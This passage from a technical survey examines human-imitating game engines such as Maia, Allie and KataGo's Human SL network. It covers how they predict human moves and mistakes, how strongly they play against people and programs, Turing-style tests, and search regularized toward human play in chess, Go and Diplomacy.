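The models could also identify players by their mistakes alone. Using only blunders from the 100 games, they identified 98.9% of players, compared with 98.3% using all moves. McIlroy-Young and colleagues take the increase as a sign that mistakes are the most distinctive moves, but it amounts to only two or three players out of 400. It matters more that blunders were enough on their own. Many of the 400 players had similar ratings, so the models must have learned more than the typical errors of a skill level. Some of these blunders may be regular slips in a player's favourite openings. The paper also puts blunders at roughly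 35% of all moves. That seems far too high next to the 11.6% that the later clock study found in severe time trouble, even if the two define blunders differently.

The personal models also gave higher probabilities than Maia 1900 to the blunders their players actually made. A coach could use this to find mistakes that one student typically makes but similar players usually avoid. But none of these tests measures how often a personal model blunders when it plays. The copies of individual players in *CHSM8* stayed close to their starting strength, so a model may learn someone's typical mistakes without becoming as weak or as strong as that person.

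An earlier paper, *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style* (2022), identified players without predicting their moves. It adapted methods for recognising people by voice to turn a player's games into a list of numbers. Players with similar styles had similar lists.

#### Learning a player from 20 games

Fewer than 1% of Lichess players have played 5,000 games, which would take around 1,000 hours. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of games needed to imitate a player to about 20 with Maia4All, the model in *Learning to Imitate with Less*. They first trained Maia-2 further on 1,100 players with long records, 100 from each of 11 rating bands, and gave each player a separate list of numbers. For a new player, a second network finds the most similar of these players and blends their lists. Training then adjusts only the blended list, which leaves little room to memorise the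 new player's few games.

With 20 games per player, accuracy rose from 51.5% for Maia-2 to 53.2%. With 500 games it reached 53.7%, so most of the gain came from the first 20. The matching network also picked the right person out of the 1,100 players 89% of the time from about 20 games, without using the openings. The earlier personal models identified the right player 81% of the time from 30 games, with only 400 candidates. But Tang and colleagues don't report accuracy on mistakes separately. Twenty games may contain too few blunders to show a pattern, in which case the model would have to predict the new player's mistakes from those of similar players.

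### Go moves that land too far away

Some differences between copies and people come from missing information. KataGo's Human SL network, for example, tends to play farther from the opponent's last move than people do. A weak player may follow the opponent around the board when a bigger move is available elsewhere. Hsueh and Ikeda measured how well the network copies this habit. If two moves are dx columns and dy rows apart, their distance is

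d = |dx| + |dy| + max(|dx|, |dy|)

so the point directly beside a stone is at distance 2. The table gives the average distance from the opponent's last move, using faithful sampling for the network.

| Rank | People | Human SL |
|---|---|---|
| 16 kyu | 6.6 | 11.6 |
| 10 kyu | 6.7 | 11.0 |
| 1 kyu | 7.2 | 10.7 |
| 6 dan | 8.0 | 10.2 |
| 9 dan | 8.8 | 10.4 |

People play farther from the last move as they get stronger, but Human SL plays slightly closer to it when imitating stronger players, so its error is largest for the weakest players. Choosing the network's most probable move instead of sampling reduced the distance only a little. The error probably occurs because Human SL doesn't receive the preceding positions. Imitation doesn't seem to be the cause, because another network, trained on strong amateurs' games for the program Leela Zero, stayed closer to the last move than Human SL did.

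Hsueh and Ikeda's correction for distance raised accuracy at 16 kyu from 40.0% to 46.8%. It gives a move a weight of 0.1 at distances above 14. The weight rises in a straight line as the distance falls to 4, then stays constant at shorter distances. They chose the slope at each rank so that the network's average distance came close to people's.

The weights explain the change in the game between 1-kyu players mentioned earlier. Black had played at R12 and White answered next to it at Q12, but Human SL gave a higher probability to J12, a big move in the middle of the board. Q12 is at distance 2 from Black's stone, so its weight at this rank is 1.6. J12 is eight columns away, which makes its distance 16 and its weight 0.1. The correction multiplied Q12's probability relative to J12's by 16, which was enough to make Q12 the network's top choice.

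Without the correction, the network chose a move that looks natural to someone seeing the board for the first time, but White had just spent several moves fighting on the right. Hsueh and Ikeda don't say whether Q12 was a mistake, and they didn't measure how many of the nearby replies in their data were mistakes. The correction also made little difference to most of the network's results against other programs, so a copy can miss a strong human habit without those results showing it.

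### Errors kept, diluted and added

An engine trained to copy a group of players is most likely to reproduce the mistakes that many of them make in the same position. Mistakes particular to one player are mostly averaged out. Suppose one player in a group of 100 chooses a certain losing move 60% of the time, while each of the others chooses it 1% of the time. A perfect copy of the group gives that move a probability of about 1.6%.

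An engine that chooses moves as often as the group plays them has the same overall error rate as the group, because its moves include every player's personal mistakes. But if it receives only the position and a rating, it draws each move from the whole group. It can make one player's typical mistake on one move and another player's on the next, so its errors may be realistic individually without forming a pattern that any one person would show. Giving the network earlier moves can reduce this problem, because they provide some evidence about who is playing. Similarly, giving it clock times keeps the errors of hurried players out of unhurried games.

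An engine that copies people can also make mistakes that no person makes. Hsueh and Ikeda point out that sampling sometimes selects a move with a probability as low as 0.1%, which may look unnatural. If a chess network wrongly gives a total probability of 1% on each turn to moves that no person would consider, it will play at least one of them in about a third of its 40-move games. Hsueh and Ikeda suggest excluding moves with very low probabilities, which would prevent many of these errors but also remove some of the rare blunders that people do make.

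## How strongly the engines play against people and programs

### The Maia bots on Lichess

Three of the nine Maia networks have played on Lichess since February 2020, where anyone can challenge them. The bots maia1, maia5 and maia9 copy players rated in the 1100s, 1500s and 1900s. In 2024, their Lichess ratings for rapid games were 1510, 1662 and 1751, respectively. The expected scores below come from the Elo formula, using the middle of each rating band.

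| Bot | Players it copies | Rapid rating | Difference | Expected score against those players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| maia1 | 1100–1199 | 1510 | +360 | 89% |
| maia5 | 1500–1599 | 1662 | +112 | 66% |
| maia9 | 1900–1999 | 1751 | −199 | 24% |

Maia1, the weakest bot, is far stronger than the players it copies, while maia9, the strongest, is far weaker than the players it copies. From the lowest rating band to the highest, the players' ratings rise by 800 points and the bots' by only 241. Players in the highest band would take about 99% of the points against players in the lowest, but maia9 should take only about 80% against maia1.

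Blitz ratings on Lichess follow the same pattern. In 2024, maia1 was rated 1459 and maia9 1644. By April 2026, maia9's rating had risen to 1686, still more than 200 points below the ratings of the players it copies.

These results are for top-choice play. According to *maia-chess*, the code page of CSSLab, the research group behind Maia, the networks always play the same move in the same position, so the bots' games vary only through opening books, which are lists of standard first moves. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues compare playing Maia 1100 to playing a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes mostly cancel out. They write that every Maia therefore plays above the level it was trained on. This is true of maia1 and maia5, but maia9's ratings contradict it.

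Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) had already found, in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, that maia9 was clearly weaker than the players it imitates at every speed except bullet. In bullet, each side has only a minute or two for the whole game, so people have almost no time to calculate and rely on intuition. Maia9 therefore probably copies its players' intuition fairly well but lacks their ability to calculate, which matters more as players get stronger and have more time.

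*Testing Maia's Puzzle Performance*, by the Lichess blogger jk_182, supports this explanation. The blogger gave three of the networks 20,552 tactical puzzles, each of which people had attempted at least 20,000 times. Based on full solutions, their puzzle ratings were 1336 for Maia 1100, 1362 for Maia 1500 and 1363 for Maia 1900. Maia 1900 had learned from much better players than Maia 1100 but was hardly better at tactics, so most of its advantage in real games presumably comes from other skills.

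Bot ratings are only rough measures of strength. If a bot always plays the same move in the same position, an opponent can find one winning game and repeat it. *Common bugs of Lichess bots* demonstrates this against another bot, sargon-4ply, and recommends choosing randomly from an opening book as the simplest fix. The same post links to a game in which maia9 failed to win from a completely won position because it didn't avoid repeating moves, which allows a draw. Both problems lower a bot's rating below what its general quality of play would suggest.

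Careless opponents have the opposite effect. Chessiverse, a company that offers games against bots, reports that people generally play a bit worse against bots than against other people, and that some try crazy sacrifices for fun. The comparison with the training bands is also imprecise, because the networks were trained on games played at several speeds between 2017 and 2019, and a rating of 1100 in those games may not equal 1100 in rapid games in 2024. Published figures also differ, and *ChessArena (2025)*, a test of how well language models play chess, puts Maia 1100 at about 1600 on human platforms. But most of these problems affect all three bots, so they don't easily explain why the bots' ratings are so much closer together than the ratings of the players they were trained on.

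### Allie's games against 2,412 people

Zhang and colleagues, who built Allie, compared several ways of choosing moves by running five systems on Lichess during the same few weeks. The systems played 7,483 blitz games against 2,412 people.

| System | How it chose its moves |
|---|---|
| Maia | The Maia network nearest the opponent's rating |
| Allie, faithful sampling | Temperature 1, with Allie's rating set to the opponent's |
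| Allie, top choice | Always the most probable move, with the rating set to 2500 |
| Allie, fixed search | Rating set to the opponent's, plus 50 search simulations per move |
| Allie, adaptive search | The same, but with more simulations where a person would think longer |

Except for the top-choice version, the aim was an even match with every opponent. Zhang and colleagues measured how far each system missed it by the skill calibration error. They sorted the opponents into groups 200 rating points wide and calculated, for each group B,

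SCE(B) = |system's performance rating against B − average rating of the people in B|

The performance rating comes from a table published by the International Chess Federation. A score of 50% gives the system a rating equal to its opponents' average. If the opponents average 1500 and the system scores 75%, its performance rating is 1693, and its error is the difference of 193 points. A score of 25% puts it 193 points below the average, which counts as the same error.

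| System | Average error | Largest error | Performance against 1100-rated players | Performance against 2500-rated players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia | 146 | 336 | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie, faithful sampling | 127 | 351 | 1134 | 2136 |
| Allie, top choice | 328 | 677 | 1799 | 2260 |
| Allie, fixed search | 80 | 166 | 1180 | 2318 |
| Allie, adaptive search | 49 | 95 | 1196 | 2528 |

With faithful sampling, Allie performed close to the level of its weakest opponents and was roughly even with players rated up to about 2100. Against players above 2400 it scored only 11.1%. Its rating input was set to that strength, but Allie couldn't play at that level without search.

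Top-choice play helped against the strongest opponents. When the opponent is rated about 2500, the faithful and top-choice versions have nearly the same rating input, so the 124-point difference between their results comes almost entirely from the temperature. The top-choice version still lost 75% of its games against players above 2400. It won nearly every game against beginners, but its rating input of 2500 and its low temperature both contributed to that, so those games don't show how much better a vote among 1100-rated players is than a single 1100-rated player.

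#### Thinking longer where people do

Adaptive search made a much bigger difference. Allie's predictions of how many seconds a person would spend on each move have a correlation of 0.70 with the actual times. The number of search simulations is

N = ⌊c × t⌋

where t is the predicted time in seconds, c is a constant and the brackets round down. If c were 10, a routine recapture with a predicted time of one second would get 10 simulations, and a difficult choice with a predicted time of 15 seconds would get 150. Zhang and colleagues chose c so that the average was 50, the same as for the fixed search.

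With this change, Allie performed at 2528 against 2500-rated players, compared with 2318 for the fixed search and 2136 without search. Allie used no evaluations from a stronger engine, and the value output that guided its search learned only from the results of human games. The search also stayed close to the moves Allie predicted people would play. Allie matched human moves 55.9% of the time with either kind of search and 55.7% without search. Human games therefore contained enough information for expert play, but Allie needed search to use it.

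The errors in the table partly reflect chance. Each combination of the five systems and eight rating groups has about 190 games on average, which gives a 95% margin of plus or minus about 50 rating points. Because the measure ignores whether an error is too high or too low, even a perfectly matched system would have an average error of around 20 points. The 210-point advantage of adaptive over fixed search against experts is harder to attribute to chance, because the margin on that difference would be about 150 points even if each had only a quarter of the average number of games.

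#### Why performance ratings depend on the opponents

When set to play its top choice at 2500, Allie performed at 1799 against the weakest players and 2260 against the strongest. A ceiling effect may explain part of this gap. If an engine loses one game in a hundred however weak the opponent is, it can't score above 99%, so its performance rating can't be more than 677 points above the opponent's rating. At that score, one more loss per hundred games lowers the performance rating by almost 90 points.

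Maia's results have a similar pattern. A bot with maia9's blitz rating should score about 1% against 2500-rated players, but in this study Maia scored 12.5% against players above 2400. Against 1100-rated players, Maia did worse than maia1's public rating would predict. Zhang and colleagues may have chosen Maia's moves differently than the public bots do, but both discrepancies would also occur if upsets were more common than the Elo formula predicts. Performance ratings from lopsided matches would then be too close to the opponents' ratings. The true strength of faithful sampling may therefore be below 2136, and even further from expert strength. This problem would affect the result for adaptive search less, because those games were nearly even.

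#### What the opponents thought

After each game, players could fill in a survey. 28.9% strongly agreed that Allie was humanlike, compared with 24.8% for Maia. The gap was wider for enjoyment, at 38.6% and 27.5%. One player, rated 1139, contrasted the top-choice version of Allie with Lichess's weakened Stockfish. The player wrote that a novice might miss a fork but would never give up the queen for no reason, and that Allie didn't seem to either.

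Stronger players had more specific complaints. A player rated 2038 won two games after the version of Allie that samples faithfully gave away a piece in what looked like a sacrifice with no follow-up. A player rated 1940 thought that the same version sometimes moved without a plan and was quite a bit weaker than they were. A player rated 2004 noticed that the version with adaptive search would trade pieces when it was a piece behind, which people usually avoid because trades leave the opponent fewer chances to go wrong. Others remarked on long pauses before obvious moves.

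All of the players knew they were playing a bot, which may have influenced what they noticed. The player who objected to the trades added that they probably wouldn't have suspected anything in a normal game.

### Go engines against programs of known rank

Hsueh and Ikeda tested KataGo's Human SL network against programs because it is hard to recruit enough people at every rank. They used GNU Go, which plays at about 8 kyu on the KGS server, and two settings of Pachi, at 3 kyu and 2 dan. They set Human SL to the same rank as each opponent, so it should win about half the games if it plays at that rank. Each pairing played 200 games.

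| Opponent and rank setting | Wins with top-choice play | Wins with faithful sampling |
|---|---|---|
| GNU Go, 8 kyu | 82.5% | 28% |
| Pachi, 3 kyu | 97.5% | 38.5% |
| Pachi, 2 dan | 96% | 24.5% |

The margins of error are between 2 and 7 percentage points, so all six results are clearly different from 50%. Top-choice play was about 270 to 640 Elo points stronger than the opponents, and faithful sampling was about 80 to 200 points weaker. If one rank equals 230 points, top-choice play was one to three ranks too strong and faithful sampling was less than one rank too weak.

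Hsueh and Ikeda explain the first result as a majority vote. They suggest two reasons for the second result: the network may not have learned the true probabilities, and one unlucky, terrible move can lose the game. The second reason isn't sufficient by itself, because people at that rank also play terrible moves. Faithful sampling makes a copy weaker than its players only if it plays such moves more often than they do, or gets into positions that it handles worse than they do.

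Hsueh and Ikeda then tried temperatures between the two extremes. In these games, they applied their correction for moves played too far from the opponent's last stone. Each figure comes from 100 games and has a margin of error of up to 10 points.

| Temperature | GNU Go, 8 kyu | Pachi, 3 kyu | Pachi, 2 dan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (faithful sampling) | 31% | 37% | 29% |
| 0.95 | 36% | 49% | 36% |
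| 0.91 | 36% | 63% | 36% |
| 0.83 | 51% | 73% | 48% |
| 0.67 | 57% | 78% | 71% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 79% | 72% |
| Near 0 (top-choice play) | 76% | 94% | 84% |

A temperature of 0.83 gave an even match at 8 kyu and 2 dan, and 0.95 gave one at 3 kyu. These adjustments are small. At 0.83, probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% become 64%, 28% and 8%. Unlikely moves lose proportionally more, with a 1% move dropping to about 0.5%, which fits the idea that rare bad moves cause much of the weakness at temperature 1. Hsueh and Ikeda found no rule for predicting the best temperature from the rank, so anyone who wants an opponent of a particular strength has to find the setting by trial.

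An engine that scores evenly against players of a given rank may still play differently from them. It may make too few of their ordinary mistakes and too many of its own, and these differences can cancel out in the results.

### Go networks trained on expert games

Networks trained on strong players' games have reached 3 dan on the Go server KGS without search. *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction* (Tian and Zhu, 2016) describes three that played people there for several months. The first, darkforest, was trained on amateur games from KGS and settled between 1 kyu and 1 dan. The second, darkfores1, was trained on professional games and reached a strong 2 dan. The third, darkfores2, was trained more carefully and held a stable 3 dan. That is well above the 4 to 5 kyu that Clark and Storkey estimated for their network, but still far below the professionals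 in the training data.

Tian and Zhu trained the second and third networks to predict the next three moves instead of one, so that they would learn to follow plans. The change barely affected accuracy but raised the win rate against Pachi by 10 to 15 percentage points. Their networks matched only about two percentage points more human moves than Maddison and colleagues' network. Yet darkfores2 won 72.6% of its games against Pachi with a deep search, compared with 11.0% for the earlier network.

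The networks had a good sense of the whole board but sometimes lost large groups of stones in basic local fights. They also occasionally misjudged ladders, in which one player chases the other's stones diagonally across the board until they reach the edge or a friendly stone. Tian and Zhu attribute this to the rarity of ladders in real games. Good players can usually foresee how a ladder will end, so they seldom play out a losing one, and networks trained on their games have few examples to learn from. Tian and Zhu had to add a small search module for ladders, so even these results don't come purely from imitating human moves.

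Other imitation networks did somewhat better. KataGo's developer recalls in *KataGo v1.15.x* that some reached 4 or 5 dan on KGS without search. Jacob and colleagues write that such networks had not exceeded the middle of the expert range on Go servers, even though they learned from top experts and masters.

### Where chess and Go differ at temperature 1

In both games, the engines vary less in strength than the people they copy. Engines that always play their top predicted move beat weak and average players but lose to experts. ChessFormer, trained only on weak players' games, fits the lower end of this pattern, since its advantage over the players it learned from disappeared as their ratings rose.

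When the engines draw moves at random according to their predicted probabilities, the results differ between chess and Go. In chess, Allie played slightly better than the 1100-rated players it was imitating and fell behind its human counterparts only at high ratings. In Go, Human SL was weaker than the players it was imitating at every rank tested, including 8 kyu, which is far from expert level.

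Part of the difference may come from the opponents. Allie played people, some of whom may not have tried hard, while Human SL played programs, which never lose concentration. Those programs may also be stronger than their nominal ranks. If so, faithful sampling could be closer to the intended level than the win rates suggest, but top-choice play would be even further above that level. Missing information about earlier moves seems less important, because the distance correction changed faithful sampling's results by less than five percentage points.

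The length of the games is a more interesting possibility. Go players often make more than 100 moves each, so small errors in the network's probabilities have more chances to compound. If imperfect learning adds a 0.5% chance per move of a losing error, such an error occurs at least once in 18% of 40-move games and 45% of 120-move games. Researchers could test this by having Human SL play on smaller boards, where games are shorter, provided its training included enough games on boards of that size.

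### Whether people can tell the engines from humans

*Turing Tests in Chess* (Eisma, Koerts and de Winter, 2024) asked 24 chess players, with an average rating equivalent to 1564 on Lichess, to identify their opponents. Each played eight blitz games, two against each of four opponents: a man rated 1136, Maia 1100, Stockfish at a low setting and Stockfish at full strength. The games began from balanced positions at move 10, so opening books gave no clue to the opponent's identity. The experimenter entered every reply after 10 seconds, so thinking time gave no clue either.

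| Opponent | Games in which the player judged it human, out of 48 |
|---|---|
| Human | 34 |
| Maia 1100 | 33 |
| Stockfish, low setting | 18 |
| Stockfish, full strength | 12 |

Players judged Maia to be human almost exactly as often as they did the real person. Both made mistakes, and players often gave those mistakes as their reason. The weakened Stockfish also made mistakes, but players more often called its moves strange. In post-game comments, they described random piece moves and missed checkmates.

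The test doesn't establish that Maia is indistinguishable from a person. With 48 games per opponent, the true gap between Maia and the human could be almost 20 percentage points in either direction. Eisma and colleagues also point out that the opponents differed greatly in strength. The man and Maia were weaker than most participants, so people who called weak opponents human and strong ones engines would have produced much the same results. At 10 seconds per move, an opponent's five minutes lasted only about 30 moves, so participants saw less of the late game, where Allie's opponents noticed many of its blunders.

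Stronger participants were somewhat more likely to mistake Maia for a person, but the correlation of 0.38 isn't statistically significant with 24 people. Eisma and colleagues suggest that experts may recognise humanlike moves more easily without realising that an engine can play them.

An informal test on Chess.com, *Can You Tell if You're Playing a Bot?*, was less favourable to Maia. Players guessed correctly 73% of the time, but only five people took part. Several times they mistook a human for a bot, including when the human had played an unusually good move.

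In *Exploring Collaboration between a Language and a Non-Language Agent*, Harini S I, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested LLAMIA, a language model that reads the internal activations of a Leela chess network. Judges took its games for human play in most trials. How impressive this is depends on how often the same judges would take real people's games for human play, since participants in Eisma and colleagues' study mistook their human opponent for an engine in 14 of 48 games. LLAMIA also learned partly through rewards and could consult a strong engine, so its success is weak evidence of what imitation alone can do.

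The engines that best match people's moves and errors in recorded games may not be the most convincing opponents. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, published in November 2026, leaves a blind test of its clock-aware network to future work. It notes that a few obvious cues in live play could matter more to people than a close overall statistical match.

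## Adding search to a model of human play

Search makes a model of human play stronger, as it did for Allie, but a model that relies on it heavily stops playing like a person. Researchers address this by penalizing the model for departing from the moves people are likely to play.

### A price for leaving human play

The price depends on the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Let τ(a) be the probability that a person plays move a, and π(a) the probability that the engine plays it. Then

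D(π‖τ) = Σ π(a) ln[π(a)/τ(a)]

where the sum runs over all moves. In words, take each move, work out how many times likelier the engine is to play it than a person, take the logarithm, and average over the moves the engine plays. The result is zero if the engine's probabilities equal the human ones. It is infinite if the engine ever plays a move that people never play.

The human-trained policy τ acts as the anchor policy. The engine looks for the policy π that maximises

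Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ D(π‖τ)

where Q(a) is the value of move a and λ sets the price. The solution is

π(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ)

So the engine multiplies each move's human probability by exp(value/λ) and rescales the results to sum to one.

Suppose people choose the first of two moves 60% of the time and the second 40%. If the second is better by 0.5 and λ is 0.5, the second move's weight is multiplied by e, about 2.72. This changes the ratio from 60:40 to 60:109, so the probabilities become roughly 36% and 64%. The table compares this policy with two simpler ones, with the first move's value set at 0.

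| Policy (first move / second move) | Average value | Divergence from people | Value minus 0.5 × divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play as people do, 60/40 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| The formula's solution, 36/64 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Always the better move, 0/100 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.04 |

With λ at 5, the engine stays close to the human odds (58/42), and with λ at 0.1, it plays the better move 99% of the time.

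A move that nobody would play keeps a probability of zero whatever its value, but search can make a rare move common. If one person in a thousand plays a move worth 0.5 more than any other, the engine plays it 0.3% of the time when λ is 0.5 and 96% of the time when λ is 0.05. Jacob and colleagues prove that the divergence can't exceed the range of possible values divided by λ, but this bound is loose. With values between 0 and 1 and λ at 0.1, the limit is 10, and an engine could stay within it while always playing a move that people choose one time in 22,000.

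### Why tree search does nearly the same thing

Monte Carlo tree search has a similar price built in. At each step it takes the move with the highest value of

Q(a) + c × τ(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

where N(a) counts the visits to that move, N counts all visits and c is a constant that the programmer chooses. Each visit shrinks a move's bonus, so the totals gradually level out. If π(a) is a move's share of the visits, levelling out means that

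Q(a) + λ τ(a)/π(a), with λ = c/√N,

is about the same for every move. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) shows that these shares approximate the solution to a problem of the same kind, value minus λ times a divergence. The divergence runs in the other direction, D(τ‖π), which makes little difference in the two-move example: the answer is 37/63 instead of 36/64. It matters more for terrible moves. The exponential formula all but eliminates them, while tree search cuts them only in proportion to how bad they are, so it should keep more of people's blunders. Jacob and colleagues did not find the exact form critical for their purposes.

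The higher c is, the more closely the engine follows human play instead of choosing moves for their estimated value. Searching longer also moves the engine away from human play unless the programmer raises c. With c at 2, λ falls from about 0.29 after 50 simulations to about 0.03 after 5,000.

### Better predictions and stronger play

Jacob and colleagues added a search of 50 simulations per move to three unchanged Maia networks. For Go, they trained their own network on about 73,000 professional games played up to 2014 and tested it on games from 2015 and 2016. Networks trained on the results of human games provided the values that guided the search, so no information came from a stronger engine. The first four numeric columns give move-matching accuracy. The last two give the share of points that the engine with search scored against the same network without it, with both sides sampling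 at temperature 1.

| c | Chess, 1100s | Chess, 1500s | Chess, 1900s | Go professionals | Score against Maia 1900 alone | Score against the Go network alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 51.1% | 52.4% | 53.2% | 57.8% | | |
| 10 | 51.2% | 52.7% | 53.6% | 58.1% | 72% | 73% |
| 5 | 51.3% | 52.9% | 54.0% | 58.3% | 80% | 81% |
| 2 | 50.8% | 52.8% | 54.3% | 58.5% | 88% | 88% |
| 1 | 49.5% | 51.9% | 53.8% | 58.1% | 92% | 95% |
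| 0.5 | 47.4% | 50.1% | 52.4% | 57.1% | 94% | 96% |

As c falls and the anchor weakens, the engine keeps getting stronger, but its accuracy at predicting human moves rises and then falls. With c at 1, Maia 1900 took 92% of the points against the same model without search, and it also predicted human moves better. With c at 0.5, it was stronger still but predicted human moves worse than it did without search. This explains why McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg had found that search made Maia's predictions worse. They had used a standard engine's settings, which suit an engine built only to win.

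Search improved accuracy in predicting the moves of players rated in the 1100s by at most 0.2 points, compared with 1.1 points for players in the 1900s, and it needed a stronger anchor for the lower-rated group. For players in the 1900s, search also lowered the cross-entropy loss from 1.440 to 1.418, which means that the whole spread of probabilities, and not only the top choice, was slightly closer to what people played.

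Playing strength alone doesn't produce this accuracy. Jacob and colleagues found that three versions of KataGo, ranging from strong amateur to superhuman, matched only 35% to 43% of human moves.

A score of 88% corresponds to a lead of about 350 Elo points. Maia9, the public bot, is some 200 points weaker than the players it copies, so a gain that large would more than close the gap. Jacob and colleagues didn't play their engine against people, though, and its lead over the same model without search may shrink against other opponents. The score was still 86% when both sides sampled at temperature 0.3, so the gain doesn't come only from removing chance mistakes caused by sampling at temperature 1.

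Search improved predictions more in slower games. For players rated in the 1900s, it added 0.8 points of accuracy in three-minute games, 1.7 in ten-minute games and 2.2 in games with 15 minutes plus 15 seconds a move, though the last figure comes from few games. Jacob and colleagues take this as a sign that people plan more when they have time to. It could also be that Maia was trained mostly on quick games and so predicts hasty moves, in which case any change that made it predict better moves would improve its accuracy in slower games, whether or not the players were planning.

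### Diplomacy, where staying human helps to win

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players command armies and fleets on a map of Europe and compete for 34 supply centres. A player who controls 18 wins, which is hard without help from others. Everyone writes orders in secret and reveals them together. In the "no-press" version the players can't talk, so they judge one another's intentions from the moves.

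Ordinary tree search doesn't work here, because the value of a player's orders depends on what the other six players order at the same moment. Jacob and colleagues instead take up to 30 likely sets of orders for each player from a network trained on human games, then simulate the turn 512 times. Each simulated player shifts towards orders that would have scored better, with a penalty of λ times its divergence from the human network. With enough repetitions, every player's policy approaches the exponential formula above, where Q(a) is the average value of a set of orders against the others' simulated orders.

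They entered one copy of this program against six copies of the imitation network. Seven equal players would average 14.3% each.

| λ | Average score |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21.1% |
| 0.01 | 44.2% |
| 0.001 | 52.7% |
| 0.0001 | 49.7% |
| 0.00001 | 46.9% |
| No penalty | 46.5% |

At λ = 0.1 the program predicted human orders as well as the imitation network did, while scoring about one and a half times an equal share. Unlike in chess and Go, search did not clearly improve the predictions. Surprisingly, the program with a light penalty outscored the one with none by six points, more than chance would easily produce given that each score has a standard error of 1.7. In a mixed pool of eight different programs the advantage was only 32.9% to 31.3%, which could well be luck.

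In chess, by contrast, every weakening of the anchor made the engine stronger. In a two-player game with one winner, a good enough move works against anyone. In Diplomacy, a player depends on others and has to guess what they will do, so an agent that develops its own conventions may misread the other players. DORA, a program trained without human data, played a two-player version at a superhuman level. In the full game, according to *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), it plays poorly with agents other than itself. It also matched only 29% of human orders in Jacob and colleagues' tests.

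The 2022 paper extends the idea from search to training. An agent trained by reinforcement learning can discover good play in its own games, but it can also drift into conventions that no person shares. A penalty for departing from a human policy is meant to prevent this drift. Developers of language models use a similar penalty in training.

### Aiming at a particular strength

A penalty for departing from human play makes an imitation model stronger, but it doesn't let the user choose how strong. *Strength Estimation and Human-Like Strength Adjustment in Games* (Chen, Shih and Wu, 2025) tried to build that choice into the search. The researchers trained a network to score each move by the strength of player it suggests, using 495,000 games from the Fox Go server in 11 groups from 3–5 kyu to 9 dan. Training pushes the groups' average scores into rank order. Given 15 games by players of the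 same unknown rank, the network identifies the right group more than 80% of the time.

The search then uses these scores to change the bonus:

Q(a) + c × [P(a) − c₁ δ(a)] × √N / (1 + N(a))

P(a) is the policy's probability for the move, as before, and δ(a) is the distance between the move's strength score, averaged over the positions that follow it, and the typical score of the target rank. A move that looks too strong or too weak for a 1-dan player, for example, loses some of its bonus when 1-dan is the target rank.

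The first version won at most 6% of its games against a fixed opponent, whatever rank the user chose, because the search kept reaching moves that people rarely play, and the scores for those moves were meaningless. Chen and colleagues fixed this by adding random moves to the training data as a twelfth, weakest rank. The repaired version won 4% of games against its own 5-dan setting when set to 3–5 kyu, and 74% when set to 9 dan.

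| Method, Go | Human moves matched | Strength adjustable |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search | 50.4% | No |
| Earlier method: search normally, then pick a move partly at random | 42.6% | Yes |
| Strength-targeted search, without random moves in training | 52.9% | No |
| Strength-targeted search, with random moves in training | 51.3% | Yes |

The version that predicted people best was useless at adjusting its strength, which is one more case of accuracy and playing level coming apart. (In chess the same version also predicted badly, at 38.9%.)

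The settings also cover a narrower range of strength than the players they represent. In chess, the repaired version scored 17% against its middle setting when set to the 1000–1199 band and 85% when set to 2400–2599. By the Elo formula, those scores put the two settings about 570 points apart, while the players in the two bands are 1,400 apart. Because the opponent was the engine itself, the win rates don't show whether any setting plays at its nominal level.

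### Engine evaluations as a clue to human moves

*Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) uses search only to predict human moves. It uses an engine's evaluation as evidence of what a strong player will have noticed, whereas the methods above search for good moves and penalize departures from human play.

Matilda takes the 16 moves that the medium-sized Maia-3 rates most likely. In over 99% of positions, these include the move the person played. Stockfish evaluates each move, and a small network trained on human games then uses the evaluations to raise or lower the moves' probabilities. Before training, the network's adjustments are all zero, so Matilda starts out identical to Maia-3. The exponential formula gives the evaluations one fixed weight, but Matilda learns how much weight to give them and can learn a different weight for each kind of position.

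On Lichess blitz games by players rated above 3000, Matilda raised accuracy from 60.1% to 66.1% and cut the loss by 18.5%. With rapid games included, the reduction in loss depended heavily on rating:

| Players' rating | Reduction in loss compared with Maia-3 |
|---|---|
| 2500–2600 | 0.5% |
| 2700–2800 | 0.6% |
| 2800–2900 | 4.3% |
| 2900–3000 | 11.9% |
| Above 3000 | 21.9% |

It's tempting to conclude that calculation starts to matter at 2800. But Carlson ran Stockfish on blitz positions only for players above 2800, so for most of the positions below that line Matilda had no evaluations to use. In rapid games, where it did have them, the loss for players rated 2700 to 2800 fell by 6.8%. (Some of that is Maia-3's unfamiliarity with rapid games, since it trained on blitz.)

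To isolate the effect of search, Carlson trained two smaller-scale versions on the same data with the same random seed, one with Stockfish's evaluations and one without. The evaluations improved prediction by 2.3% for players rated 2800–2900 and by 9.6% for those above 3000. The version without them beat Maia-3 by only half a percent. Leela's evaluations worked about as well, except above 3000, where they improved prediction by 6.6%.

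#### Which positions benefit

In about 5% of the test positions, Maia-3's first choice was at least a pawn worse than the best candidate. These positions accounted for roughly a third of the total improvement. Players rated above 3000 avoided that move in 83% of them, so Maia-3 was predicting mistakes that these players mostly don't make.

Carlson gives more prominence to a 41% improvement in positions where Maia-3's favourite move failed and the player found Stockfish's top move. Because this figure includes only positions where the player agreed with Stockfish, any model that leans towards Stockfish will look good. Matilda's predictions were about 4% worse when the player chose a different move.

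#### Cheats and professionals

Between 76% and 98% of the raw positions above a rating of 3000 came from bots or from accounts that Lichess had flagged, mostly for cheating. Carlson removed these, which left 105 players in the top group of the test. If any undetected engine users remain, Stockfish will be good at predicting their moves.

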